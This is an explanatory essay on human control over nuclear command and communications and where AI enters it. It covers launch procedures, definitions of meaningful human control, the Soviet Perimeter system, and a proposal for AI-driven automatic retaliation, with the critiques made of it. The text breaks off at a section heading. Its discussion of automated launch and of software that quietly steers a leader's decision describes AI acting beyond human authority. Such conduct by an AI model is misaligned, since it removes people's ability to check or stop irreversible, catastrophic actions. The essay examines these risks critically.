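# Human control over nuclear and other strategic weapons, and fallback procedures that work without AI

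## How a nuclear launch order is made and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state orders, releases or holds back its nuclear weapons. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states needs a way to detect an incoming attack and to send its leaders' decision to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft that may be thousands of kilometres away. Several of these states have declared that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They are also bringing artificial intelligence into their armed forces, including into some of the systems that would warn a leader of an attack. What these declarations mean in practice depends on what those systems do at each step, and more is public about the American system than any other.

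In the United States only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes that authority, which US officers call nuclear command and control, from NC3, the equipment, procedures and people through which the president exercises it. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, counts more than 100 NC3 systems in the Air Force alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports workshop participants' estimate of more than 200 programmes across the whole network. A few commands do the main work. NORAD, a joint US–Canadian command, warns of attack. Space Command manages sensors and communications satellites. Strategic Command plans and conducts nuclear operations and oversees NC3 as a whole. Admiral Richard Correll,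 who now heads Strategic Command, described this division of labour before taking the post, in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*).

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls this by its usual name, the always/never rule. Specialists call the first half positive control and the second negative control. Measures that serve one can weaken the other. Spare radio links and airborne command posts help a genuine order get through, but every extra path for a genuine order is also a path for a false one. Codes, locks and the rule that two people must act together help prevent any other use, but a fault in any of them could block a genuine order. The United States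 put more weight on "never" after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when it fitted more of its weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks that block arming without the right code. According to Hays, the designers of these locks made the process slow on purpose, to leave room for a last human check. Anyone who proposes a new component for NC3, including AI, has to show that it will neither miss a real attack nor help start a war over a false alarm.

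### From detection to launch

Hays traces the sequence for a hypothetical Russian first strike in the middle of a European crisis. The first sign would probably come from the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which detect the heat of rocket engines and can register a launch while the missile is still climbing. Ground radars pick it up later, once it has risen above their horizon. Radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England cover the polar routes, while others on Cape Cod and in California cover the sea, from which submarines could launch missiles. US practice requires agreement between at least two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles, such as heat and radar echo, because a fault or a trick of the light that affects one will seldom affect the other. Waiting for the radar delays confirmation. The United States also closed its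 southward-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, so officers might have less to check the satellites against if a missile came from the south.

Officers at NORAD next assess whether the signals amount to an attack, and on what scale. During the Cold War, the United States kept this work separate from Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, so that the same people would not both report an attack and respond to it.

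If the indications hold up, duty officers convene a series of secure conferences. The first is for assessing the warning data. Next, a missile attack conference connects the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The last is for overseeing the sending of orders. Each conference follows a script so that participants get the essential facts quickly and someone records their decisions.

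The president then chooses. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans, authentication codes and communications equipment. Planners have prepared strike options in advance, from a limited strike meant as a signal to a large attack on the other side's forces, and Strategic Command can adapt them to the crisis. The planners have therefore settled much of the decision before the president sees the options.

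To give the order, the president reads codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The codes confirm the president's identity but do not verify the warning behind the order.

The Pentagon command center, working with Strategic Command, turns the order into an emergency action message, a short, heavily encrypted text. It goes out over several routes at once, including ultra-high-frequency radio, protected satellites, and E-6B Mercury aircraft that trail long wire antennas. The aircraft send very low frequency signals, which penetrate seawater, so a submarine can receive an order without surfacing and giving away its position. If the ground command centers are out of action, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified rules, and the aircraft's crew can launch land-based missiles by radio.

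Finally, the crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm it independently and act together, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Commanders can still recall a bomber after this, but they cannot disable an intercontinental missile once it has left its silo.

### The minutes available

Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and that of an attack by submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles at only minutes. These are totals for the whole chain. The leader gets what is left after subtracting the steps before the decision and the steps after it:

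time for the leader = total warning time − time to assess and convene − time to authenticate, transmit and launch

Hays's account gives no official figures for the last two terms, but the calculation is useful with almost any plausible numbers. If each takes five minutes, thirty minutes of warning leaves the leader twenty. Fifteen minutes of warning leaves five for the briefing, the questions and the choice among options. A launch from a submarine close to the coast, with ten minutes of warning, leaves the leader no time.

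The subtraction matters only if the leader wants to launch before the enemy warheads land. This is called launch on warning, which means firing a retaliatory strike after sensors report an attack but before its effects arrive. A state might consider it because land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions an adversary knows, so a state that waits may lose them. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, and their crews can wait for hours or days. Shanahan similarly contrasts the mere minutes available in a launch-on-warning case with the days or weeks of deliberation possible in others. The United States does not say which course it would take. Its plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the first detonations and riding out the whole attack, and officials regard the uncertainty as useful for deterrence. In answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll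 opposed lowering the alert level of the land-based missiles, arguing that they are the most responsive part of the force. That responsiveness keeps launch on warning available as an option, which would leave a leader only minutes to decide whether to fire missiles that cannot be recalled.

The strongest military case for AI in NC3 is that it could allow more time for a decision. Hays suggests that if software made warning data clearer sooner, more people could confer for longer before the president had to choose. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop saw the appeal but thought fast analysis might instead encourage fast decisions. They also pointed out that a government can create decision time in other ways, such as by changing doctrine, and that nobody had compared the risks of these approaches with those of using AI.

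### Russia, China and Britain

In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase for communicating in a nuclear crisis. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s designed for use if an attack killed the leadership. According to the best-known account, David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leaders had to activate it in advance. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the General Staff were dead, duty officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces. Soviet engineers automated much of the chain decades before machine learning was useful for this, but they left the last action to people.

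China's government publishes its nuclear principles but few details. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), bases its account of the command structure on a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US research body. According to that report, a nuclear order would most likely go from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military authority, directly to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands. China also pledges never to use nuclear weapons first. A state that plans to retaliate only after a nuclear attack has less need to decide quickly, although a Chinese white paper of November 2025 lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities the country is building.

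Britain prepares for the loss of its leaders with written instructions. Early in the job, when no attack is under way, each prime minister decides what the captains of the Trident submarines should do if all communications fail, and puts those instructions in "letters of last resort". Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

### What counts as AI

People use the term AI for at least three kinds of software, and the differences matter more in NC3 than almost anywhere else.

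Fixed-rule automation follows rules written by programmers, such as raising an alert when a heat source stays above a set brightness for a set time. An engineer can read the rule to find out why the system raised an alert. American nuclear warning has used such automation since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network processed radar data by computer. By the 1970s, warning satellites were automatically matching infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from the background.

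With machine learning, developers supply examples instead of rules. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, and often nobody can state the resulting rule. The program can pick up patterns that engineers didn't think to specify, but it can also fail on inputs unlike its training examples. This is a problem in this field because no one has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers must rely on test launches, space launches and simulations.

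Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text. They write summaries, arguments and plans, whereas a warning algorithm produces detections. Language models can also reach a headquarters through ordinary office software, without anyone having decided to put them into a nuclear system. A model that can access other programs and has permission to act through them is called an agent.

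The loose use of "AI" explains an apparent contradiction between two well-informed sources. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures. A few months earlier, participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly agreed that parts of the American system already used AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. But rule-based programs counted as "classic AI" at the workshop, where the example given was software that fuses data from several command centers for early warning. Participants would say only that the United States was probably exploring machine learning, and they did not know whether the same was true of generative models such as ChatGPT. The two accounts are consistent if Shanahan was referring to the newer kinds of AI. For the same reason,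 a government's promise to keep AI out of a nuclear function means very little unless it specifies which kinds of AI it covers.

### What is known about AI along the chain

Official statements are few and broad. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decision-making, and that there were opportunities to bring them into the architecture of nuclear systems. He also promised to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person authorises it. Correll, who took over in December 2025, used stronger language in March 2026, calling AI integral to the command's mission. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that at the command's annual Deterrence Symposium Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems alongside NC3 modernisation.

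None of these statements specifies where AI is used in the launch sequence. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists Strategic Command's missions as including nuclear operations, NC3, global strike, missile threat assessment and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum. Correll's sentence could be true whether the software allocates radio frequencies or assesses an attack. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Correll's later statement shows a change of emphasis, but not necessarily of policy.

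**Sensor analysis** is the step with the best evidence of real AI use. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and the Space Force is exploring AI to help tell real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. The infrared satellites now in service have been formally certified for nuclear use under classified rules. The Pentagon is adding many more tracking satellites in several orbits, and it is deploying new networks, which may feed NC3, before anyone has worked out how to certify them. Machine learning is well suited to combining data of uneven quality from so many sources, but Hays leaves open how much weight officers should give the combined picture. For China, Saalman cites work since 2015 by the state missile maker CASIC on target recognition with deep learning and on merging data from several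 radars. She also cites a press report that researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy had used AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders. Neither source establishes that such software runs in a Chinese warning center.

**Planning and decision support.** Little public information exists about AI in this step. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced trials of generative AI for 15 kinds of use, including command and control and decision support, but it named no nuclear application. A larger programme, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is meant to use AI to link sensors and weapons across all the services. It is for conventional war, though Hays considers its tools directly relevant to nuclear forces. The workshop participants ranked planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier places for AI, because good data are scarce and a person under time pressure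 can hardly check the result. AI may also reach this step without anyone installing it there. The Pentagon's Project Maven has used computer vision to analyse surveillance imagery since 2017, and federal agencies are piloting language models for general work. Shanahan warns that assessments made with such tools may feed into nuclear recommendations without the deciders knowing it. This is a reasonable inference from how intelligence is passed along, but it is inherently hard to document.

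**Communications and cyber defence.** The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, is developing software agents that defend critical networks on their own. Hays expects that similar tools could detect jamming and reroute messages faster than human operators. According to Saalman, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists a very low frequency receiver, a terminal for bomber crews and the presidential voice-conferencing system as systems that could use AI, but this does not mean that AI has been installed in any of them. In China, a military unit reportedly awarded a contract in November 2020 for an AI-based platform to sense cyber threats. The report does not link the platform to nuclear networks.

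**Maintenance and the stockpile.** Officials speak most freely about using AI to maintain nuclear weapons, which is also the use furthest from a launch decision. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, has published a strategy for using AI in the design, manufacturing, certification and surveillance of the stockpile. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories would use its models for purposes including nuclear weapons security, and that it would help install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The US Air Force uses drones to collect maintenance data on the surfaces of its B-52 bombers. Indian reports describe AI in the production of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. Workshop participants saw little danger in uses like these, where people have time to check the output, and some thought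 these uses would make the weapons safer.

There is almost no evidence of AI in the last step, arming and launching the weapons. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the American Trident II submarine missile, and notes that the guidance system of the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt. Hays discusses AI in the weapons' electronic locks only as a possibility, with the risk that it would remove the delay the locks are meant to create.

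This evidence makes countries hard to compare. Saalman ranks the United States first for official material on AI and nuclear forces, with China a distant second. Indian officials have been unwilling to discuss the subject, although their government published an outline of its command structure in 2003, under which only a Political Council led by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. American forces may therefore seem the most automated only because they are the best documented. For all three countries, Saalman relies on technical journals, trade press and company announcements, and much of the wording is conditional. China's H-20 stealth bomber, for example, "may" include automated decision aids. The survey is therefore good evidence of the functions for which each state wants AI, but weak evidence of what is in use today.

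Much of the equipment in the American NC3 system is too old to support current AI. The workshop participants saw this as an opportunity, because NC3 modernisation was still at an early stage and its designers could decide in advance where AI should not be used. As of 2025, the participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for making that decision. Some design work has gone ahead anyway. The secure communications satellites that the Pentagon plans to field by the 2030s, which will carry emergency action messages, have a modular architecture that allows machine learning to be added later.

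## What makes human control meaningful

A promise to keep a human "in the loop", such as the one General Cotton gave the Senate, is weaker than it sounds, because it can be kept even when software supplies everything the human knows about an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a warning chain that contains no people. Software reads the satellite and radar data, classifies the signals as an attack and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, which the leader accepts or rejects. A human is still in the loop, because no missile is launched without the leader's order. Campaigners and scholars added the word "meaningful" to "human control" to exclude such arrangements, though they had armed drones in mind, not nuclear weapons.

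### From "human control" to "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In March 2013 a British minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this assurance with a 2011 defence ministry doctrine note, in which officials described it as "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on data from its own sensors, and thought this could be legal. The two positions could be reconciled because someone always sets a weapon's mission beforehand, so in a loose sense every weapon is under human control.

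The group asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and it set three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a system has suggested a target, and the effects of hitting it. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. The word "individual" mattered because a person who switches on a weapon that then makes several attacks, each needing its own assessment, no longer controls them. Other users of the phrase soon dropped that word. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), warned that people using the phrase could now mean control over a whole weapon system, its critical functions or a single attack.

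Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person in a room who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. This control isn't meaningful, because the person fires every shot without knowing anything about the targets or the consequences.

Horowitz and Scharre were just as critical of definitions that demanded too much. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, had said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack. Catapult crews had neither full awareness of the target area nor a way to stop a stone after launching it. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet Horowitz and Scharre counted that pilot as being in control, because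 the pilot understands the weapon and can judge whether the shot is right. They proposed three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and they are properly trained on a weapon that engineers have designed and tested for control. They warned that without some such definition, the phrase would become "an empty platitude".

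Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 widened the subject from the moment of firing to everything around it. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates to UN talks in Geneva, listed four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
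- timely human action, with a chance to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard

"Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the weapon, and at machine speed another system might have to intervene. They wanted states to build in control before a war, through design, purchasing and training, as well as during and after it. Preparation matters especially in nuclear command, where a leader with a few minutes to act can use only what others prepared years earlier. They also accepted that governments would have to decide politically how much control is enough.

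### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to identify the idea behind all these lists. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an act if the process that produced it was their own and would have responded to strong reasons against the act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for control.

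They call one condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results so far are not enough to prove this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, until researchers found that it was looking at the snow in the background. It would have called any husky in the snow a wolf. What counts is how the system would behave if the facts were different. For a nuclear warning system this comes down to two statements, both of which must be true:

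- If an attack were under way, the system would report one.
- If no attack were under way, the system would not report one.

Engineers can test the first statement with simulated attacks. The second is harder to test, because false alarms come from causes that nobody thought to simulate. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then showed an attack. A realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so someone had to look outside that data to recognise the error. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore concludes that an AI assigned to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack.

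The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. Although everyone acts in good faith, nobody is in control, because no one person meets both requirements. Something similar could easily happen between the contractor who builds a warning algorithm and a president who sees only its output.

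Under the theory, a person can be responsible for an outcome even if they are absent or unable to control events when it happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. This matters for orders that leaders give in advance. The theory doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track, though a president, the officers who plan the strikes and the engineers may want different things from the same software.

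### In the loop, on the loop and the American terms

A system with a human "in the loop" needs that person's authorisation to act, while one with a human "on the loop" acts by itself unless the person stops it. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with on-the-loop defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, and these have caused little controversy. A nuclear launch system designed this way would launch unless an officer stopped it, so an officer who was dead or cut off would have the same effect as one who agreed.

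According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), humans "in the loop" in nuclear command historically included the people who verified and analysed warning data and dealt with technical faults, as well as those who decided on a launch. A state that automated the checking of this data and left humans only the final approval could still say it had a human in the loop.

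For most weapons, the Pentagon avoids the word "control". Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment by setting the rules for a defensive system and choosing when to switch it on, without approving each shot. To support this judgment, the directive requires realistic testing, operator training, protection against tampering and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. But the United States speaks of human control in nuclear decisions, and Saalman points out that this double standard could cause problems with equipment used for both nuclear and non-nuclear missions.

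"Positive human action" means that a person must do something before the process can continue. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for such actions in executing the president's nuclear decisions. Requiring them helps protect against a launch by a machine alone, but it does not improve the quality of the decision, since the person watching the light bulb also performs a positive action with every press.

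### From many attacks to one decision

Battlefield control is usually spread over many people. Horowitz and Scharre accept that one person may pick a target while another releases the weapon, and that each is responsible for their own part. In the American nuclear system, one person decides whether to launch. Many others handle the order after that, but their job is to confirm that it is genuine and carry it out, so adding more of them would not add a check on whether the attack is real.

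The risk from machines is also different in nuclear command. Article 36 was worried about weapons that choose targets and fire, but the more likely problem here is software that shapes what the leader believes and which responses the leader considers. A rule that covers only the final act would not address this problem.

A president who relies on warning software is worse off than a pilot who relies on radar, because pilots practise with their equipment, and they and their commanders find out when it goes wrong. After the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, killing the pilots, the army investigated and learned from the failures. Nobody has comparable experience of warnings of a large nuclear attack. American presidents do not even take part in the regular nuclear exercises, according to *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024),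 by the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin.

Accountability changes the most. In the literature on battlefield weapons, it is a central part of control, partly because people take more care when they expect to answer for their actions. After a large nuclear exchange, there might be no court or parliament to answer to, and a leader who expects to die within the hour has little reason to fear an inquiry. Nuclear control must therefore depend mainly on conditions that someone can check in advance.

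### A test with five conditions

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reported that states had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. The theories above do provide the material for a test. Control over a decision to use nuclear weapons is meaningful if the person who decides has all of the following at the same time:

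1. Independent information: at least one account of the situation that has not passed through the software giving the advice. Two programs that read the same data feed count as one source.
2. Enough time to hear the evidence, ask a question and get an answer.
3. Understanding of the advice, including what the system was trying to achieve, what it left out and how it is known to fail.
4. Authority to decide, which the people who must carry out the decision recognise.
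5. A real option to refuse or delay, with consequences that the state can bear.

Meaningful human control depends on several conditions, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, an hour of deliberation is of little use to a leader whose only evidence is wrong.

People who plan nuclear forces will probably resist the fifth condition most. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, another article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defends the president's sole authority on the ground that speed and nimble deliberation are central to deterrence. The test gives nobody else a veto, so it does not conflict with sole authority. It requires the leader to be able to wait, which depends less on the software than on having enough weapons that would survive an attack, such as those on submarines at sea.

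A leader who has six minutes to choose among three responses ranked by software has authority, but is only approving what the software offers, not exercising meaningful control. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) gives six minutes as the most time that a president might have. Spending two minutes on each response would leave no time to ask whether the attack is real. If the same software also assessed the warning, the leader has no independent information. The ranking shows which response scored best, but not whether the software was scoring surviving missiles, enemy losses or the chance of a ceasefire. If waiting is not one of the three responses, the leader may not even think of it as a choice.

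Fairly modest changes could produce a different result with the same software and the same six minutes. A radar officer could report separately what the radar shows. The leader could have questioned the ranking method months earlier and rehearsed with it. The list of options could start with waiting. Removing the AI would not be enough to make human control meaningful. Human planners already choose and arrange the options in the president's briefcase, and a president who has never practised may have too little time and understanding even when using only paper. AI adds the possibility that one fault will distort both the evidence and the list of responses.

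A launch crew carrying out a valid order would fail almost every part of the test. The two officers in a missile control centre do not know why the order came, have no time to find out, and have no authority to reconsider it. According to a Congressional Research Service primer quoted by Lowther and McGiffin, the military must transmit and implement the president's order and cannot overrule it. This is a defect only if the crew are counted as the people who provide meaningful control. Their role is to check that the order is authentic and to take an action that no computer fault can perform for them. Replacing them with software would not change the president's control, but it would remove a barrier against a launch that no president had ordered.

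Delegation in advance is harder to judge. A leader who fears an attack on the capital may authorise a commander to use nuclear weapons if the capital falls silent. The commander then makes the decision and needs to meet all five conditions. The leader provides the authority. The time available varies, since a submarine captain may have days while an officer responsible for silos under attack may have minutes. The commander is most likely to lack information, because the silence that triggers the delegation also cuts off sensors and intelligence, and it can have innocent causes. An order that says "You may launch" leaves room for judgment, but "launch if you hear nothing for four hours" puts the commander in the position of the person with the light bulb. As with the drunk driver, responsibility can be traced to the leader's earlier choice under either order, but only the first lets the commander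 respond to facts the leader did not foresee.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system is the nearest thing to a real test case, and experts disagree about how automatic it was. According to Hoffman, duty officers had to launch the command rockets. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) puts their number at three and calls the system "semiautomated". West Hawaii Today (2012) calls it "partially automatic" in an account of the career of Colonel Valery Yarynich, who was responsible for getting it to work before it entered service in 1985. Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 article mentions no officers. In its account, once the leaders have switched Perimeter on, losing contact with them counts as proof that they are dead and leads to the launch of the rockets.

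Part of the disagreement may come from people describing different parts of the same system. Rijmenants (2010) reports that Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee, described the "Dead Hand" as one of two triggers for the command rockets in a published 1995 interview with American interviewers. If one trigger was automatic and the other needed a human order, both descriptions could be partly right. The account with officers in a bunker is better supported for the system as a whole, because it fits the work of an engineer who helped build it. None of this establishes how Perimeter works now. General Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, has said that it is functioning and "even improved", in an interview quoted by Russian Defense Policy, a blog on the Russian armed forces, but he did not specify the improvements.

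If the officers existed, they had authority because the leaders had activated Perimeter. They could probably also understand the system, since its launch conditions were few and fixed. But their information came from the system's own sensors, when every communication link that might have contradicted those sensors had failed. These accounts do not establish whether the officers were free to wait. If they were not, their role was only to carry out the launch, and activating Perimeter was the last meaningful decision. If Perimeter had a fully automatic mode, nobody would have met any of the conditions for meaningful control after it was activated.

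Perimeter may nevertheless have improved control at an earlier stage. Lowther and McGiffin note that it gave Soviet leaders an opportunity to ride out an attack without losing the ability to retaliate. A leader who trusted it could have waited when a warning was uncertain, instead of launching at once for fear of being killed first. Automating the later steps of a launch can therefore give a human more time to make the first decision. The risk is that the system might kill millions of people because of broken communications and a misread explosion.

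### The argument for automatic retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States consider going further. They argue that deterrence works only if an adversary believes it cannot prevent American retaliation. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to arrive, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin think hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may soon make it impossible to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send the order in time. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

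Lowther and McGiffin described four ways the United States could deal with having less time to respond to an attack. It could build forces able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming, or place weapons near its adversaries so that they have as little time to respond as it does. It could also build an AI-based system that detects an attack, selects a response that the president approved beforehand and directs the forces to carry it out. This system would differ dangerously from Perimeter because it would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles and would not need to wait for a nuclear explosion. Lowther and McGiffin did not claim that the technology was ready. They wrote that AI's failures were "numerous", and their main purpose was to get the problem of shrinking time taken seriously.

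Their 2024 article describes a more developed design. Early in a term, the president goes through possible attacks with advisers and chooses a response to each. In manual mode, the system speeds up the warning and shows the president the earlier choice. In automatic mode, which the president could announce to an adversary during a crisis, the system matches the attack to the nearest scenario and authorises the response chosen for it. Several algorithms of different design must agree on each assessment, and a human steps in if they don't. Lowther and McGiffin argue that this gives the president more control than the present system, because a calm decision in peacetime is better than a panicked one during an attack.

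This is a serious argument, and under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, the president's early decision is not enough reason to dismiss it. But the conditions for control never hold at the same time. In the peacetime meeting, the president has time, understanding, authority and freedom to refuse, but no information about the attack that will come. When the warning arrives, the machine receives that information and no person uses it. Real attacks will also differ from the rehearsed ones, and the president never approved the rule for choosing the "nearest" scenario in the way a person approves a particular strike.

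In *Whither Skynet* (2019), Luke O'Brien, a specialist in weapons of mass destruction, disputed the premise that leaders now have less time to respond to an attack. He noted that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning, although they cannot tell where it will land. Submarines with cruise missiles could already approach Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien also doubted that an automated system could cope with the data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, but that program had accurate information about the board. An adversary would feed misleading signals to American sensors before a war and destroy some of the sensors once it began.

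O'Brien was not opposed to AI in intelligence work. In autumn 1962, American analysts had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Nobody connected the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Software that connected them in time would have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, that they probably faced nuclear weapons there, while leaving all decisions to people.

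The political scientist Michael Horowitz, speaking to Field, raised the lack of real training data. He also thought that the United States could tolerate shorter warning because it was confident that enough of its forces would survive to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin had already objected that a second strike comes only after someone has struck first and many Americans are dead. But launching automatically would not stop the missiles already in flight. It would save American missiles that might otherwise be destroyed in their silos, and it might discourage an attack in the first place. Submarines that would survive an attack also discourage one, and they do so without requiring anyone to trust a warning.

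Requiring several algorithms to agree is weak protection if they all read the same feed. A training tape like the one in 1979 could deceive all of them, however differently they were built. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Lowther and McGiffin also want to keep the existing rule that infrared satellites and radars must agree, which is much better protection. But waiting for the radar uses up some of the time the automatic system is supposed to save.

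Their remaining argument is that an attack could kill the president before any order goes out. O'Brien's remedies are cheaper and keep a person in charge: mobile command posts, letters of last resort on submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. Each would have to meet the conditions for delegated authority, but a submarine captain can at least doubt the letter's instructions.

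### Two objections to the phrase

Russia rejects "meaningful human control" as a legal term. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it called human control an important constraint on weapons with AI and said that responsibility for using force lies with a human. But it opposed putting the term into international agreements because it has no clear definition in international law. The Arms Control Association records that Russia objected in the same way to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and even to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". Its objection therefore covers most of the likely replacements.

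Russia is right on the facts. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law, twelve years after Article 36 introduced it. Some of the vagueness was deliberate, since Roff and Moyes valued the phrase for giving governments that did not yet agree room to negotiate. A treaty can address this by defining the term for its own purposes, preferably through concrete conditions such as a separate source of information. A state that rejected the phrase for lacking a definition, and also rejected every definition, would be objecting to the obligation itself.

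Opponents of nuclear weapons can also object that, if no use of a weapon that destroys cities is acceptable, a rule about who must decide, and how carefully, makes the weapon look respectable without making it less destructive. Governments could cite their careful procedures when other countries ask them to disarm. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which Roff and Moyes mention as an example of scientists taking responsibility for their work, called on states to renounce nuclear weapons rather than supervise them better.

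The theory of control does not answer this objection by showing that nuclear use could be right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a wrong purpose. In one of their examples, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and the attack is both under control and criminal. A leader could likewise meet all five conditions and order an atrocity. The conditions reduce the risk that a false alarm or an unexamined recommendation will lead to nuclear war, and that risk lasts as long as the weapons exist. A treaty could require the conditions and also state that meeting them does not make any use of nuclear weapons lawful.

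## How AI advice can weaken a human decision

A leader can lose control of a nuclear decision without giving any authority to a machine. The president still gives the order and crews still check the codes, but software may already have determined most of the decision. It can do this by filtering what the leader learns, limiting the options, shortening the time to decide, or working well enough in routine use that people trust it during an attack, when that trust is not justified. Any of these can undermine the five conditions for meaningful control.

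### Four routes

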